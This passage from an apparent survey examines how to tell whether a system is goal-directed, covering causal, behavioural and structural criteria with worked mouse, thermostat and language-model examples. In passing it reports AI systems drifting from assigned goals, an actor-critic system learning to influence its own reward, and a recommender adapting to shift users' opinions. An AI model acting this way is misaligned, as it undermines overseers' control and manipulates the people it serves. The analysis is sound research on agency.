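The eight models in the blocks study are now old, but researchers have since studied similar questions in other systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on navigating grids it could see in full. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time in 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

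When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. This resembles the conflict between cheese and lamp, since the goal in the instructions predicts most of the model's moves while another influence explains many of the errors.

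Other errors may have come from false beliefs. Arghal and colleagues used probes of the model's internal activity to reconstruct a map of where it took itself and the goal to be. On average, 57.9% of its mistaken moves would have been correct on that map. Some of these matches must be chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in a grid with few walls. Still, a measure that compared the moves only with the real grid would have counted them all as errors.

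An agent can also fail to persist because it loses track of its work. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked language-model agents to keep working until an external check confirmed a set number of valid, distinct items. In some settings, agents with standard control software completed no tasks, while software that tracked the remaining work raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%. The standard agents failed partly because they lost count, which an observer might have mistaken for not caring about the target. The improvement also makes it less clear where the agent's boundary lies, because the persistence belongs to the model and the software together.

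Prompts that discourage effort affect models more reliably than prompts that encourage it. Everitt and colleagues found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and that telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried ten such prompts on five models. Discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and performance, but encouraging ones helped only some models. The models' ratings of their own motivation, from 0 to 100, also correlated with how well they did (r between 0.33 and 0.41). This correlation is limited evidence of motivation, because the models may have given high ratings to tasks they could do, such as explaining code, and low ratings to tasks they couldn't, such as counting to a billion.

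Whether a model keeps to its goal can depend more on what it has just read than on pressure to abandon the goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models running a simulated hedge fund kept to their assigned goal of maximising profit even under such pressure. But when they started with the record of a weaker model that had drifted from the goal, they often continued to drift. A score measured without that record would not have predicted this.

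## Adapting to changed consequences: the causal criterion

MEG and the comparison of description lengths judge a system by its behaviour in the situations it meets, so a system can pass by luck. Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it found that its actions affected the world in a different way. They posted this definition in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2023.

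A rock that blocks a pipe fails this test. Only a rock of that size would stop the water, so someone who only watches the rock can't distinguish it from something that is trying to stop the flow. But if a plumber widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size and the water runs past it. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The test also works for a system with a single two-way choice. Describing that system's behaviour by a goal can hardly make the description shorter, but even a very simple policy can change when its consequences do.

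### Variables and the rules behind them

A causal graph has a point for each variable, and an arrow from A to B if changing A, with everything else held fixed, changes B. In Kenton and colleagues' example of a mouse on ice, the variables are the direction the mouse chooses (D), the square it lands on (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U).

D → X → U

These arrows show which variables affect which, but not how. Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that determines it from its causes. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Arrows can run between mechanisms too. If the mouse changes its policy when the ice gets more slippery, there is an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D.

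Suppose that the mouse slips to the wrong side with probability 0.25, and that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. This mouse can't smell the cheese, so it has only these odds to go on. If it chooses right, it succeeds either by landing on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30. An experimenter can reverse these odds by changing either mechanism.

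| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows the odds switches sides if either mechanism changes, but chooses its original side if both do. A smaller change may not affect its choice. If the chance of slipping rises only to 0.4, going right still succeeds 58% of the time, so it remains the best policy.

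Changing a mechanism is different from changing a variable on one trial. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left once, the mouse can't know and goes right as usual. If the experimenter puts it there on nine trials out of ten from then on, the mouse can learn to go left. Kenton and colleagues therefore measure the policy after learning has settled.

### From experiments to goals

Their procedure finds the arrows by testing every pair of variables, including mechanisms. The experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one variable and checks whether the other changes. The mouse's policy changes with both the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese.

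Two cut-off tests then separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it.

- Cut a variable off from its effects, and see whether the policy still responds to that variable's mechanism. Suppose that someone hands out the cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse lands. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Nothing in the graph lies downstream of getting the cheese, so the policy's response to the cheese passes this test.
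- Cut the choice off from its effects, and see whether the response disappears. If a conveyor belt carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, moving the cheese no longer changes its policy. The policy had responded to the cheese only because the mouse's choice made a difference to whether it got any.

An arrow between mechanisms is terminal if it passes both tests. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism. It is a utility, something the agent values for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

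The number of experiments grows quickly as variables are added. In a forum discussion, Zachary Kenton estimated offhand that the work increases with the square of the number of variables, but this counts only the pairs. For each pair, the procedure may also have to try every setting of all the other variables. The mouse example has three variables and three mechanisms, so even with two settings for each there are up to 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments. With 20 variables and mechanisms in total, there could be over 10 million. More efficient methods exist if the experimenter can assume more about the system. Tom Everitt, a co-author, said in the same discussion that an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment isn't possible yet, and that the main value of the work is to describe an experiment one could run in principle.

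### What the guarantee assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every variable correctly if five assumptions hold. Real systems can break each of them.

| Assumption | A system that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and no two agents share a utility | A person and a robot helper with the same goal, whom the procedure merges into one agent |
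| Agents respond in the best possible way to every change | An animal that keeps to its habits, or a person with biases |
| An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one | A mouse that drifts from side to side when both are equally good |
| Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing to them | A marble in a bowl, depending on the choice of variables |
| The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way | A company, a species or an economy |

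The procedure can also miss an agent that gets what it wants only by influencing someone else's policy. Suppose a parent praises a child for tidying her room and cares only about whether the room is tidy. The praise comes after the tidying, so it can affect the room only if the child's policy takes it into account. But the procedure holds the child's policy fixed while testing the parent's, so praise makes no difference to the room. The parent's policy therefore doesn't respond, and the procedure fails to identify the parent as an agent.

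Finding a decision requires weaker assumptions than the full theorem. It is enough that the graph includes something the agent cares about, that the experimenter can change it enough to alter the agent's policy, and that the agent can respond to the change. For example, a mouse that chooses the better side only 60% of the time goes right with probability 0.6 when the cheese is on the right and 0.4 when it is on the left. Ten trials under each condition would rarely reveal this difference, but a hundred usually would, and the procedure would then give the same result as for a perfect mouse. The criterion therefore avoids the false negative that a test for optimal behaviour would produce.

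However, the procedure checks only whether the policy changes, not whether the change is an improvement. A mouse that chose the worse side 60% of the time would get the same diagram, and we can infer that it wants the cheese only if we assume that it behaves optimally. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the result is all or nothing, although goal-directedness seems to come in degrees.

### The marble and the choice of mechanisms

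The assumption about terminal arrows matters more than it appears to. Take a marble in a bowl of syrup, and let the variables be the direction it moves and its final height. If someone reshapes the bowl so that the lowest point is on the marble's left instead of its right, the marble goes left. If someone levels the floor, so that the final height is the same wherever the marble goes, it stays put, and raising or lowering the whole floor makes no difference. The rule for the marble's movement therefore responds to how movement affects height, and stops responding when movement has no effect on height. The procedure therefore classifies the direction as a decision and the height as a utility.

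If the marble isn't an agent, it violates the theorem's assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply. But an observer would already have to know that the marble isn't an agent to rule the case out, because the experiments alone would produce the same diagram for a small creature that preferred to be low down.

One solution is to include the slope under the marble as an ordinary variable. The marble then always follows the same rule, "move downhill", so its mechanism never changes and it does not count as an agent. A better experiment would keep the slope at the starting point fixed and change only what lies further along. If the ground slopes down to the right but soon turns uphill, and a deep pit lies behind a ridge on the left, the marble still goes right. A mouse could learn to climb the ridge if there were cheese in the pit. But this stricter test might also exclude a bacterium that can only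 follow the local gradient.

Relabelling can also stop the procedure from identifying the mouse as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the causal definition, note that a mouse that can locate the cheese also follows one rule, "go to the cheese". The procedure finds an agent if the graph represents this mouse with mechanisms, but not if the cheese's position is an ordinary variable and the graph includes no mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition includes no criterion for what counts as a mechanism. MEG avoids this problem by not using mechanisms.

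Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, makes a similar point in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' work. To apply the definition to a physical system, an observer must decide what counts as a policy and which of the policy's causes represent the system's influence on the world. Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because of something that represents a desire to save its queen. He doubts these questions have objectively right answers, and thinks the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

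Everitt replied that repetition provides a natural way to draw the line. Suppose a gambler plays two rounds on a slot machine, choosing an arm and receiving a payout in each. The gambler's policy in the second round depends on the arm and the payout in the first. If we leave out the first round's results, the graph has an arrow from the machine's payout rule to the gambler's later policy. Treating the two rounds as one then gives a graph with mechanisms. On this account, choices and payouts vary within each round, while the mechanisms are the rules that generate them, which a player can learn about between rounds.

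This works for a mouse that an experimenter tests every day, but less well for a company deciding on a one-time merger. Roman Leventov, another commenter, adds that people can change their policy in response to a single event, without waiting for the next round. He also argues that a mechanism that nobody can intervene on is a product of the modeller's imagination. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) likewise classes the causal definition among approaches that model agents from the outside, whose results may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

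Dependence between mechanisms can also be hard to spot in AI systems. Some researchers had proposed training a content recommender on predicted clicks instead of real ones. A model of the user would make the predictions from the user's original opinions. Judging by the causal graph, such a system would have no reason to shift people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build the user model from data on past users. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and the recommender's policy would change with it. The system would therefore be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, which the original graph didn't show because it left out the mechanisms.

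### Making sure the system knows

A system that doesn't respond to a change may not be an agent, or it may be an agent that hasn't noticed the change. An experimenter can tell a person that the cheese has moved, but a mouse has to find out for itself. After the move, a mouse that keeps going right sees its success rate drop from 70% to 30%. Even if it knows that these are the only two possible rates, it needs about nine trials on average before the evidence favours the lower one by 20 to 1. An observer who stops after three or four trials might wrongly conclude that a mouse that can learn is not an agent.

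It is also hard to check what the mouse has learned without relying on its choices. If it still goes right after fifty trials, it might not have noticed the change, or it might not want the cheese. A separate sign of knowledge would help, such as sniffing towards the left before setting off. For a species or a government, it isn't obvious what would count as noticing a change.

Other agents complicate this further. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) notes that earlier models with several agents assumed that either all or none of them know about an intervention before choosing their policies. It extends the models to cases where only some agents know. For example, one mouse may see the experimenter move the cheese while its rival doesn't, so only the better-informed mouse can adapt at first.

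### Thermostats and the people who design them

A finished thermostat fails the causal test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is too cold, and the room gets colder. Under the older feedback accounts, the thermostat counted as goal-directed because it could correct for an open window, but an open window doesn't reverse the heater's effect.

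Kenton and colleagues say that most trained AI policies also fail the causal criterion, because training has ended and the policy no longer changes. For example, if the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's policy network, playing without search, would keep choosing moves that gain territory. A giant lookup table also fails, because its entries stay the same whatever its outputs cause.

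The result changes if the observer includes the process that created the system. Designers who knew that the heater would cool the room would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Training under the new rules of Go would likewise have produced a different network, so the training process counts as an agent, though the finished network doesn't.

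Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This is why a thermostat seems goal-directed in a normal house but not in one with an altered heater. Everitt extends the idea to the spinal reflex, which would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. He suggests reserving the term "proper agents" for agents that can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or evolved again. He thinks humans qualify but an ant probably doesn't.

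Leventov objects that most people think of agents as physical objects, and a thermostat plus its history isn't a physical object in any ordinary sense. A bigger problem is that including the creation process makes the criterion too permissive. The makers of a bottle cap would have made a wider one for a wider bottle, so the cap and its manufacture together meet the criterion. If a plumber picked the rock from a heap because it fitted the pipe, the rock and the plumber also meet it, although a rock that rolled in by chance would behave identically. In both cases only the people adapt. Treating the cap or the rock as part of the agent therefore looks like a boundary error, and the thermostat qualifies by the same argument.

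Leaving out the creation process also causes a problem. The safety worry behind the definition was that a system might keep pursuing its goal in unforeseen situations, and a trained network could do this without changing its policy. Knowing that the training process was the agent is little help to someone who has to deal with the network after training.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as a change of policy. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but it may read in its instructions that two buttons have swapped functions and press the other one. Its policy for that conversation has changed, although the rule that maps any text to its next output is the same. Similarly, if a mouse's policy takes into account its whole history of trials, learning is part of the policy, and moving the cheese doesn't change it. The criterion therefore gives a definite answer only once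 the observer specifies how long the system has to adapt and which changes count as new information rather than a new policy.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. They borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. Someone who feels cold can fetch a coat within minutes, but a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), a more recent framework based on interventions, has the experimenter specify the boundary, scale and time horizon in advance. Specifying the time horizon removes the apparent contradiction about the thermostat, because the device doesn't adapt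 overnight but its design may adapt over several years. It doesn't settle whether an observer should call the device or its design the agent.

### One agent or two

The number of agents can also depend on which variables the observer includes. In actor-critic learning, a common way to train AI systems, one component (the critic) predicts the reward for each action, and another (the actor) chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Training adjusts the critic to make its predictions more accurate.

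Suppose action 1 earns a reward of 3 and action 2 earns 5. Once the critic has learned this, the actor chooses action 2. The experimenter then swaps the rewards. If the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps choosing action 2, because it responds only to those predictions. If the critic can learn, it corrects its predictions and the actor switches to action 1. The procedure therefore finds two agents, neither of which has the real reward as its utility. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's is the accuracy of its predictions.

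If the observer leaves out the critic and its predictions, the remaining system switches actions when the rewards change, so the procedure finds one agent, whose utility is the real reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate descriptions at different levels of detail. A diagram that includes both components but treats the critic as the only agent is wrong. This error matters for safety because the diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward, although in practice the system learns to do both. Leventov prefers to model the actor and critic as one agent from the start, with the critic's predictions as part of the mechanism behind the actor's choices.

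*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, proves that the single-agent diagram is legitimate, which Kenton and colleagues had not done. It shows that every change to a mechanism in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that both models then predict the same results. It also proves a limit on grouping. An agent is non-trivial if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. If none of the parts responds to any other mechanism, combining them can't produce a non-trivial agent, provided that the simpler model still distinguishes all the inputs to the combined variable. For example, treating a pile of rocks as a single object doesn't make it an agent.

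Jørgensen and colleagues also tested whether countries behave like single agents, using a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens who voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared this prediction with one that ignored the change in preferences.

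| How citizens decide | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the effect of their vote on others | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | −9.3% |

Under the first two rules, a country responded to changed preferences much as a single agent would. Under the third, the single-agent model's predictions were worse than those made by ignoring the change. Part of that failure may be noise, since no model could predict which citizen the lottery would pick.

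## Internal structure: planning, world models and lookup tables

An observer can apply most of the criteria so far without examining a system's internals. Structural accounts instead require an agent to have certain internal components. The fullest version requires three: a representation of the agent's goals, a world model for computing the effects of possible actions, and a planner that chooses an action by comparing those effects with the goals.

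A mouse built this way would predict that the left path leads to cheese and the right path to a wall, rank the cheese above the wall, and go left. A mouse that just turned towards the stronger smell would also go left, without predicting anything. The two would behave differently if the smell came through a grating that the first mouse already knew it couldn't pass.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a narrower definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), for optimisers rather than agents. An optimiser searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in but does no searching, so it isn't an optimiser. The definition doesn't require a world model or any effect on the surroundings, so Flint's program for finding the square root of 2 qualifies, although it lacks one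 of the three parts of an agent.

| System | Represents a goal | Has a world model | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Perhaps, in its dial | No | No |
| Square-root program | Yes | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo with its search switched on | Yes | Yes, the rules of Go | Yes |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone | Unclear | Unclear | Not by design |
| Giant lookup table | No | No | No |

The policy network is the hard case because training could have produced the equivalent of a search in its weights, even though nobody programmed one. Hubinger and colleagues wrote their definition with this possibility in mind.

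### When behaviour implies structure

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the question, describes the claim that it does as a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has defined the terms well enough to prove or refute it.

A giant lookup table seems to be a counterexample to the conjecture that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like architecture. Garrabrant's version allows for such tables by counting architecture in the system's history, since an agent may have been needed to fill in the table. Dennett replied to Block in much the same way. Allowing for history makes the conjecture less useful to an observer, who wants to know what is inside the system now.

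Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to exclude lookup tables by their size. The plan is to run every policy in a wide range of environments and keep only those that perform well and have a short enough description. Altair hopes to show that the remaining policies must have more and more agent structure as the runs get longer, the performance standard rises and the limit on description length falls. That limit can't fall below the description length of the shortest real agent, or no good policy will be left. The environments must also vary enough that simple tricks fail. If they were all mazes without loops, following the left-hand wall would always lead to the end. Altair describes this as a plan for a theorem and does not yet define "agent structure".

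Size provides a strong but limited argument against lookup tables. Suppose a system receives one of 10 possible observations at each step. After 20 observations there are 10²⁰ possible histories, so a full table needs 10²⁰ rows for the last step alone. At 2 bits for each choice among four moves, those rows would fill 25 million terabytes. A one-gigabyte program has room for about one row in 25 billion. If it does well across all these histories, it can't be looking up each answer, so it must be computing something.

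It may not be computing much, however. If the best move depends only on the latest observation, a table with 10 rows does as well as one with 10²⁰. A thermostat needs only two rows, however long it runs. A table also needs rows only for histories that can occur. If the world is deterministic and always starts in the same state, a fixed policy produces only one history, so 20 rows are enough for 20 steps.

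In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Cross proves a small part of what Altair wants. Cross models policies as finite automata, machines with finitely many internal states that read their input one symbol at a time, and tests them in environments that keep growing. A finite table eventually runs out of rows and falls back on a default action, so in the long run its total success grows no faster than that of a constant policy, one that always takes that action. An automaton whose success grows faster than that of every constant policy therefore can't be a table. Cross shows that it must contain at least two separate loops that lead to different actions.

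A thermostat has two such loops, because it stays in its "on" state while it reads "cold" and in its "off" state while it reads "warm". The theorem rules out finite tables, but Cross acknowledges that a system with two loops can still be far from being an agent.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seemed to settle a related question with a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They defined a good regulator as one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible, measured by the outcome's entropy. They proved that a regulator can achieve this by always responding in the same way to the same state of the system, and they called this fixed pairing of states with responses a model.

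The theorem's standard is so low that the rock that blocks a pipe counts as an ideal regulator and a model of the water supply. Suppose that water arrives at 1, 2 or 3 litres a minute. The rock responds to every rate in the same way, by staying in place, and the outflow is always zero, which is perfectly predictable. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models*, where they point out that the supposed model can be a constant function, with one response to every state.

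The theorem's measure of success also does not depend on the regulator's goal. A jammed heater that keeps a room at a steady 40 degrees scores as well as a thermostat that keeps it at a steady 20.

### Recovering a causal model from choices

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a more informative result about agents that cope with change. The agent's decision affects how well it does but not its surroundings. An experimenter changes the surroundings and tells the agent what the change is. The experimenter may fix a variable, shift it or swap its values, and may make the change only with a certain probability.

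If the agent responds to every such change with the best available policy, an observer who knows its utility function and its policies can reconstruct both the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects its utility. The observer does this by finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another.

For example, suppose that a mouse chooses left or right and that the cheese is on the right with probability p, which the observer doesn't know. The experimenter lets the mouse know that she will move the cheese to the left with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. Going right now succeeds with probability (1 − q)p, so the mouse should switch to the left once this falls below 1/2. If the mouse switches at q = 4/9, then

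(1 − 4/9) × p = 1/2, so p = 0.9

An observer learns less from a mouse that chooses less carefully. If the mouse accepts any choice whose chance of success is within 0.1 of the best, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.39 and q = 0.5, so the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 0.82 to 1. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall while the shortfall is small.

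The choices also reveal what causes what. Suppose a lamp always shines on the side where the cheese is, either because the lamp controls the cheese dispenser or because the cheese triggers the lamp. If the experimenter moves the lamp by hand, a well-informed mouse will follow it in the first case and ignore it in the second. The correlation is the same in both cases, so a mouse that had learned only the correlation would get one of them wrong.

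This result builds on the causal criterion by showing what a system must have learned if it adapts well enough. That standard is demanding, because the agent has to cope with changes to every variable that matters, whereas most animals cope with changes to only a few. The proof doesn't cover tasks in which actions change the environment, such as navigating a maze, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to them. The method also fails in a few finely balanced environments because some variable makes no difference to the expected utility.

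### General agents

In 2025, Richens and colleagues removed the restriction on actions. Their agents act in a fully observable world with finitely many states and can reach any state from any other. An agent receives a goal along with its observations. The goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between sequences. The goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

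Suppose that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then work out from its policy the probability P that an action will lead from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

On the ice from the earlier example, the mouse has a 0.75 probability of landing on the side it chose. The formula gives these limits on the error in an observer's estimate of that probability.

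| Depth of goals | Success compared with the best possible | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 0.32 |
| 50 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 500 | 90% | 0.03 |
| 500 | 10% | 0.09 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have learned a good deal about the world if it does this well on very long tasks.

The observer recovers the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals. Suppose the mouse must try to step right 100 times, and its first move commits it to succeeding either more than k times or at most k times. A mouse that chooses well will commit to "more than k" when k is 74 or less and to "at most k" when k is 75 or more. From the switch at 75, the observer can infer that each step succeeds about 75% of the time.

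Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. In *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, Santiago Cifuentes, a research fellow at Dovetail, has announced an extension to agents that do and to partially observed worlds.

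This theorem should not be used as a test for agency, because it covers only systems that can take on many different goals. That excludes the thermostat, but also a mouse whose only goal is cheese and a network whose only goal is to win at Go. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next moment without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities. A simple animal that lives from moment to moment could therefore be an agent without a world model.

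### Encoding a model and using one

It is also unclear whether the agents covered by the theorem use their world models. A giant lookup table could pair every history and goal with the move that a general agent would make. The table would have the same policy as the agent, so the theorem would apply to it too, and an observer could extract the same probabilities from it. But nothing in the table would predict the effects of an action. Similarly, someone could redraw a town's street map from printed directions between every pair of addresses, although a driver can follow those directions without looking at a map.

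Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say they have shown that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Their result therefore settles less of Garrabrant's question than their paper's title suggests. The size argument adds some support, because a compact system can't store all those directions separately. But it could still store general rules for choosing moves without working out where the moves lead.

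The most direct way to test whether a system uses its world model is to change it and see whether the system's behaviour changes. In an experiment described by Richens and Everitt, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the language model predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that could not arise in its training data. This shows that it used the representation to make its predictions, because altering a mere by-product would not have changed them.

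The Othello network used a representation of the board but did not have a player's goal of winning. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to a program whose task was to solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its designers had given it no world model, but its internal activity represented moves it would make later, and altering those representations changed what it did. A program can therefore plan even if nobody built planning into it, though one example doesn't show that every program that behaves the same way plans.

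Programmers sometimes build a planner and a world model into an agent deliberately. The system SimuRA uses a language model to simulate the effects of possible actions and then chooses among them, so both are explicit in its code. This is unusual. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the world models of current language-model agents are mostly implicit and spread across the prompts, the network's weights, databases, tools and the software that controls the agent. An observer who examined only the network would miss some of this structure and might wrongly conclude that the agent had none.

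### Reading beliefs from internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer a test that requires knowing exactly how a system works inside. POMDPs are the partially observable decision processes described earlier. The system is a machine that updates its internal state with each input and whose output depends only on that state.

The observer proposes a POMDP, with hidden states, probabilities and rewards, and a map that assigns a belief about the hidden state to each internal state. The machine passes if two conditions hold:

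- Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief.
- In every internal state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

Their example uses a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The hidden world has two states. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1 that, under the map, represents the probability that the world is in state 1. The machine takes action 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

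Suppose that the number is 0.5, so the machine takes action 2. After that action, the world moves to state 1 with probability 0.5 if it was in state 1 and 0.4 if it was in state 2. The probability of state 1 is now 0.45. The machine then receives a signal that has probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

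The machine's own equations also take it from 0.5 to 0.648, as the test requires. The second condition holds only if the numbers that Biehl and Virgo list as rewards are penalties. In state 1, action 1 scores 4 and action 2 scores 0, yet the machine takes action 2 when it assigns state 1 a probability of 1.

The test requires the machine's beliefs to be consistent, but not to be true. It therefore doesn't exclude the mouse for walking down a corridor to where the cheese had been the day before, whereas the comparison of description lengths classed that mouse as a device. However, the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the test excludes any animal whose updates only approximate it.

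It is also far too easy to pass, because the observer is free to choose the hidden world. For any machine whose present state and input together determine its next state, the observer can choose a world that sends it random inputs and responds to each one by changing state exactly as the machine does. If the map interprets each machine state as certainty that the world is in that same state, the machine's beliefs always update correctly. If the observer also imagines a reward that copies the machine's outputs, like the utility functions that copied a policy, its actions are always optimal too. A thermostat and a giant lookup table that keeps track of its place both pass this way.

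The same machine may also pass under a more natural interpretation, so the map from internal states to beliefs is not unique. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation, so one machine can be part of many agents. The test is more informative if the observer fixes the hidden world, the rewards and the map in advance. With Sondik's problem and the map above, a machine that went from 0.5 to 0.7 after that signal would fail.

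### Probes for goals

Probes are classifiers that researchers can apply to a network's internal activity without knowing exactly how the network works. Xu and Rivera tried one in 2024 on LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta language model now several generations old. They trained versions of the model on mathematics problems, some using every token (a word or part of a word) in each text and others using only one token picked at random. They compared the second kind of training to a sparse reward, which an agent gets only in a few situations and may have to plan for.

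The classifier learned to tell the two kinds of model apart by their internal activity. It also worked on models trained with a different set of problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten tokens between the two kinds, although it had not been trained on any such models. It had clearly detected some trace of the training method. But nobody had shown that the models trained on one token were more goal-directed. All the models were learning to predict text, and Xu and Rivera assumed that sparse training could serve as a proxy for having a goal.

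Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes of this kind can work, because different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether a probe could identify from the weights which task each network had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals.

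The experiment only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. Its probe used the networks' raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's used the activity that the weights produce. Networks with very different weights can produce similar activity. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor example of pursuing a goal.

Their other objection is harder to answer. A mouse might look for cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. A probe would then find a representation of yellow but none of cheese, because the goal depends partly on what is yellow in the mouse's surroundings. Painting the cheese blue would show what the mouse responds to, but it wouldn't settle whether its goal had been cheese or yellow things.

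Probes for particular goals have done better than probes for goal-directedness in general. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a network trained to guide a simulated mouse through mazes to cheese. Eleven of its internal channels tracked the cheese's location, and changing them partly redirected the mouse. The network also had other goals, depending on the situation. Arghal and colleagues' probes of GPT-OSS-20B likewise recovered the model's internal estimate of its goal's location. In both studies, the researchers already knew which task the system had learned and looked for the matching representation. Such probes can locate a suspected goal, but they can't show whether an unfamiliar system has one.

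### Rules that change themselves

Kagan and colleagues look for a simpler kind of structure, which they consider necessary for agency but not sufficient. They divide systems into three classes by how they process information:

- Class I systems react without memory. Apart from noise, an observer could work out the input from the output.
- Class II systems transform their input in a way that loses information, and may remember past inputs, but the rule for transforming it stays fixed.
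- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier outputs.

Only Class III systems can be agents on this account. Kagan and colleagues illustrate the account with simulated electronic components, and their Class III example gradually adjusts its sensitivity according to its recent activity. Nobody would call that component an agent, but this is not a counterexample, because being Class III is meant to be necessary for agency, not sufficient.

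Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang bang" thermostats in Class II, but these are two names for the same device. By their definitions it belongs in Class II, because you can't tell from the heater being on whether the room is at 12 degrees or 18. The thermostat in their simulation switches on and off at fixed intervals whatever its input, so it doesn't control anything.

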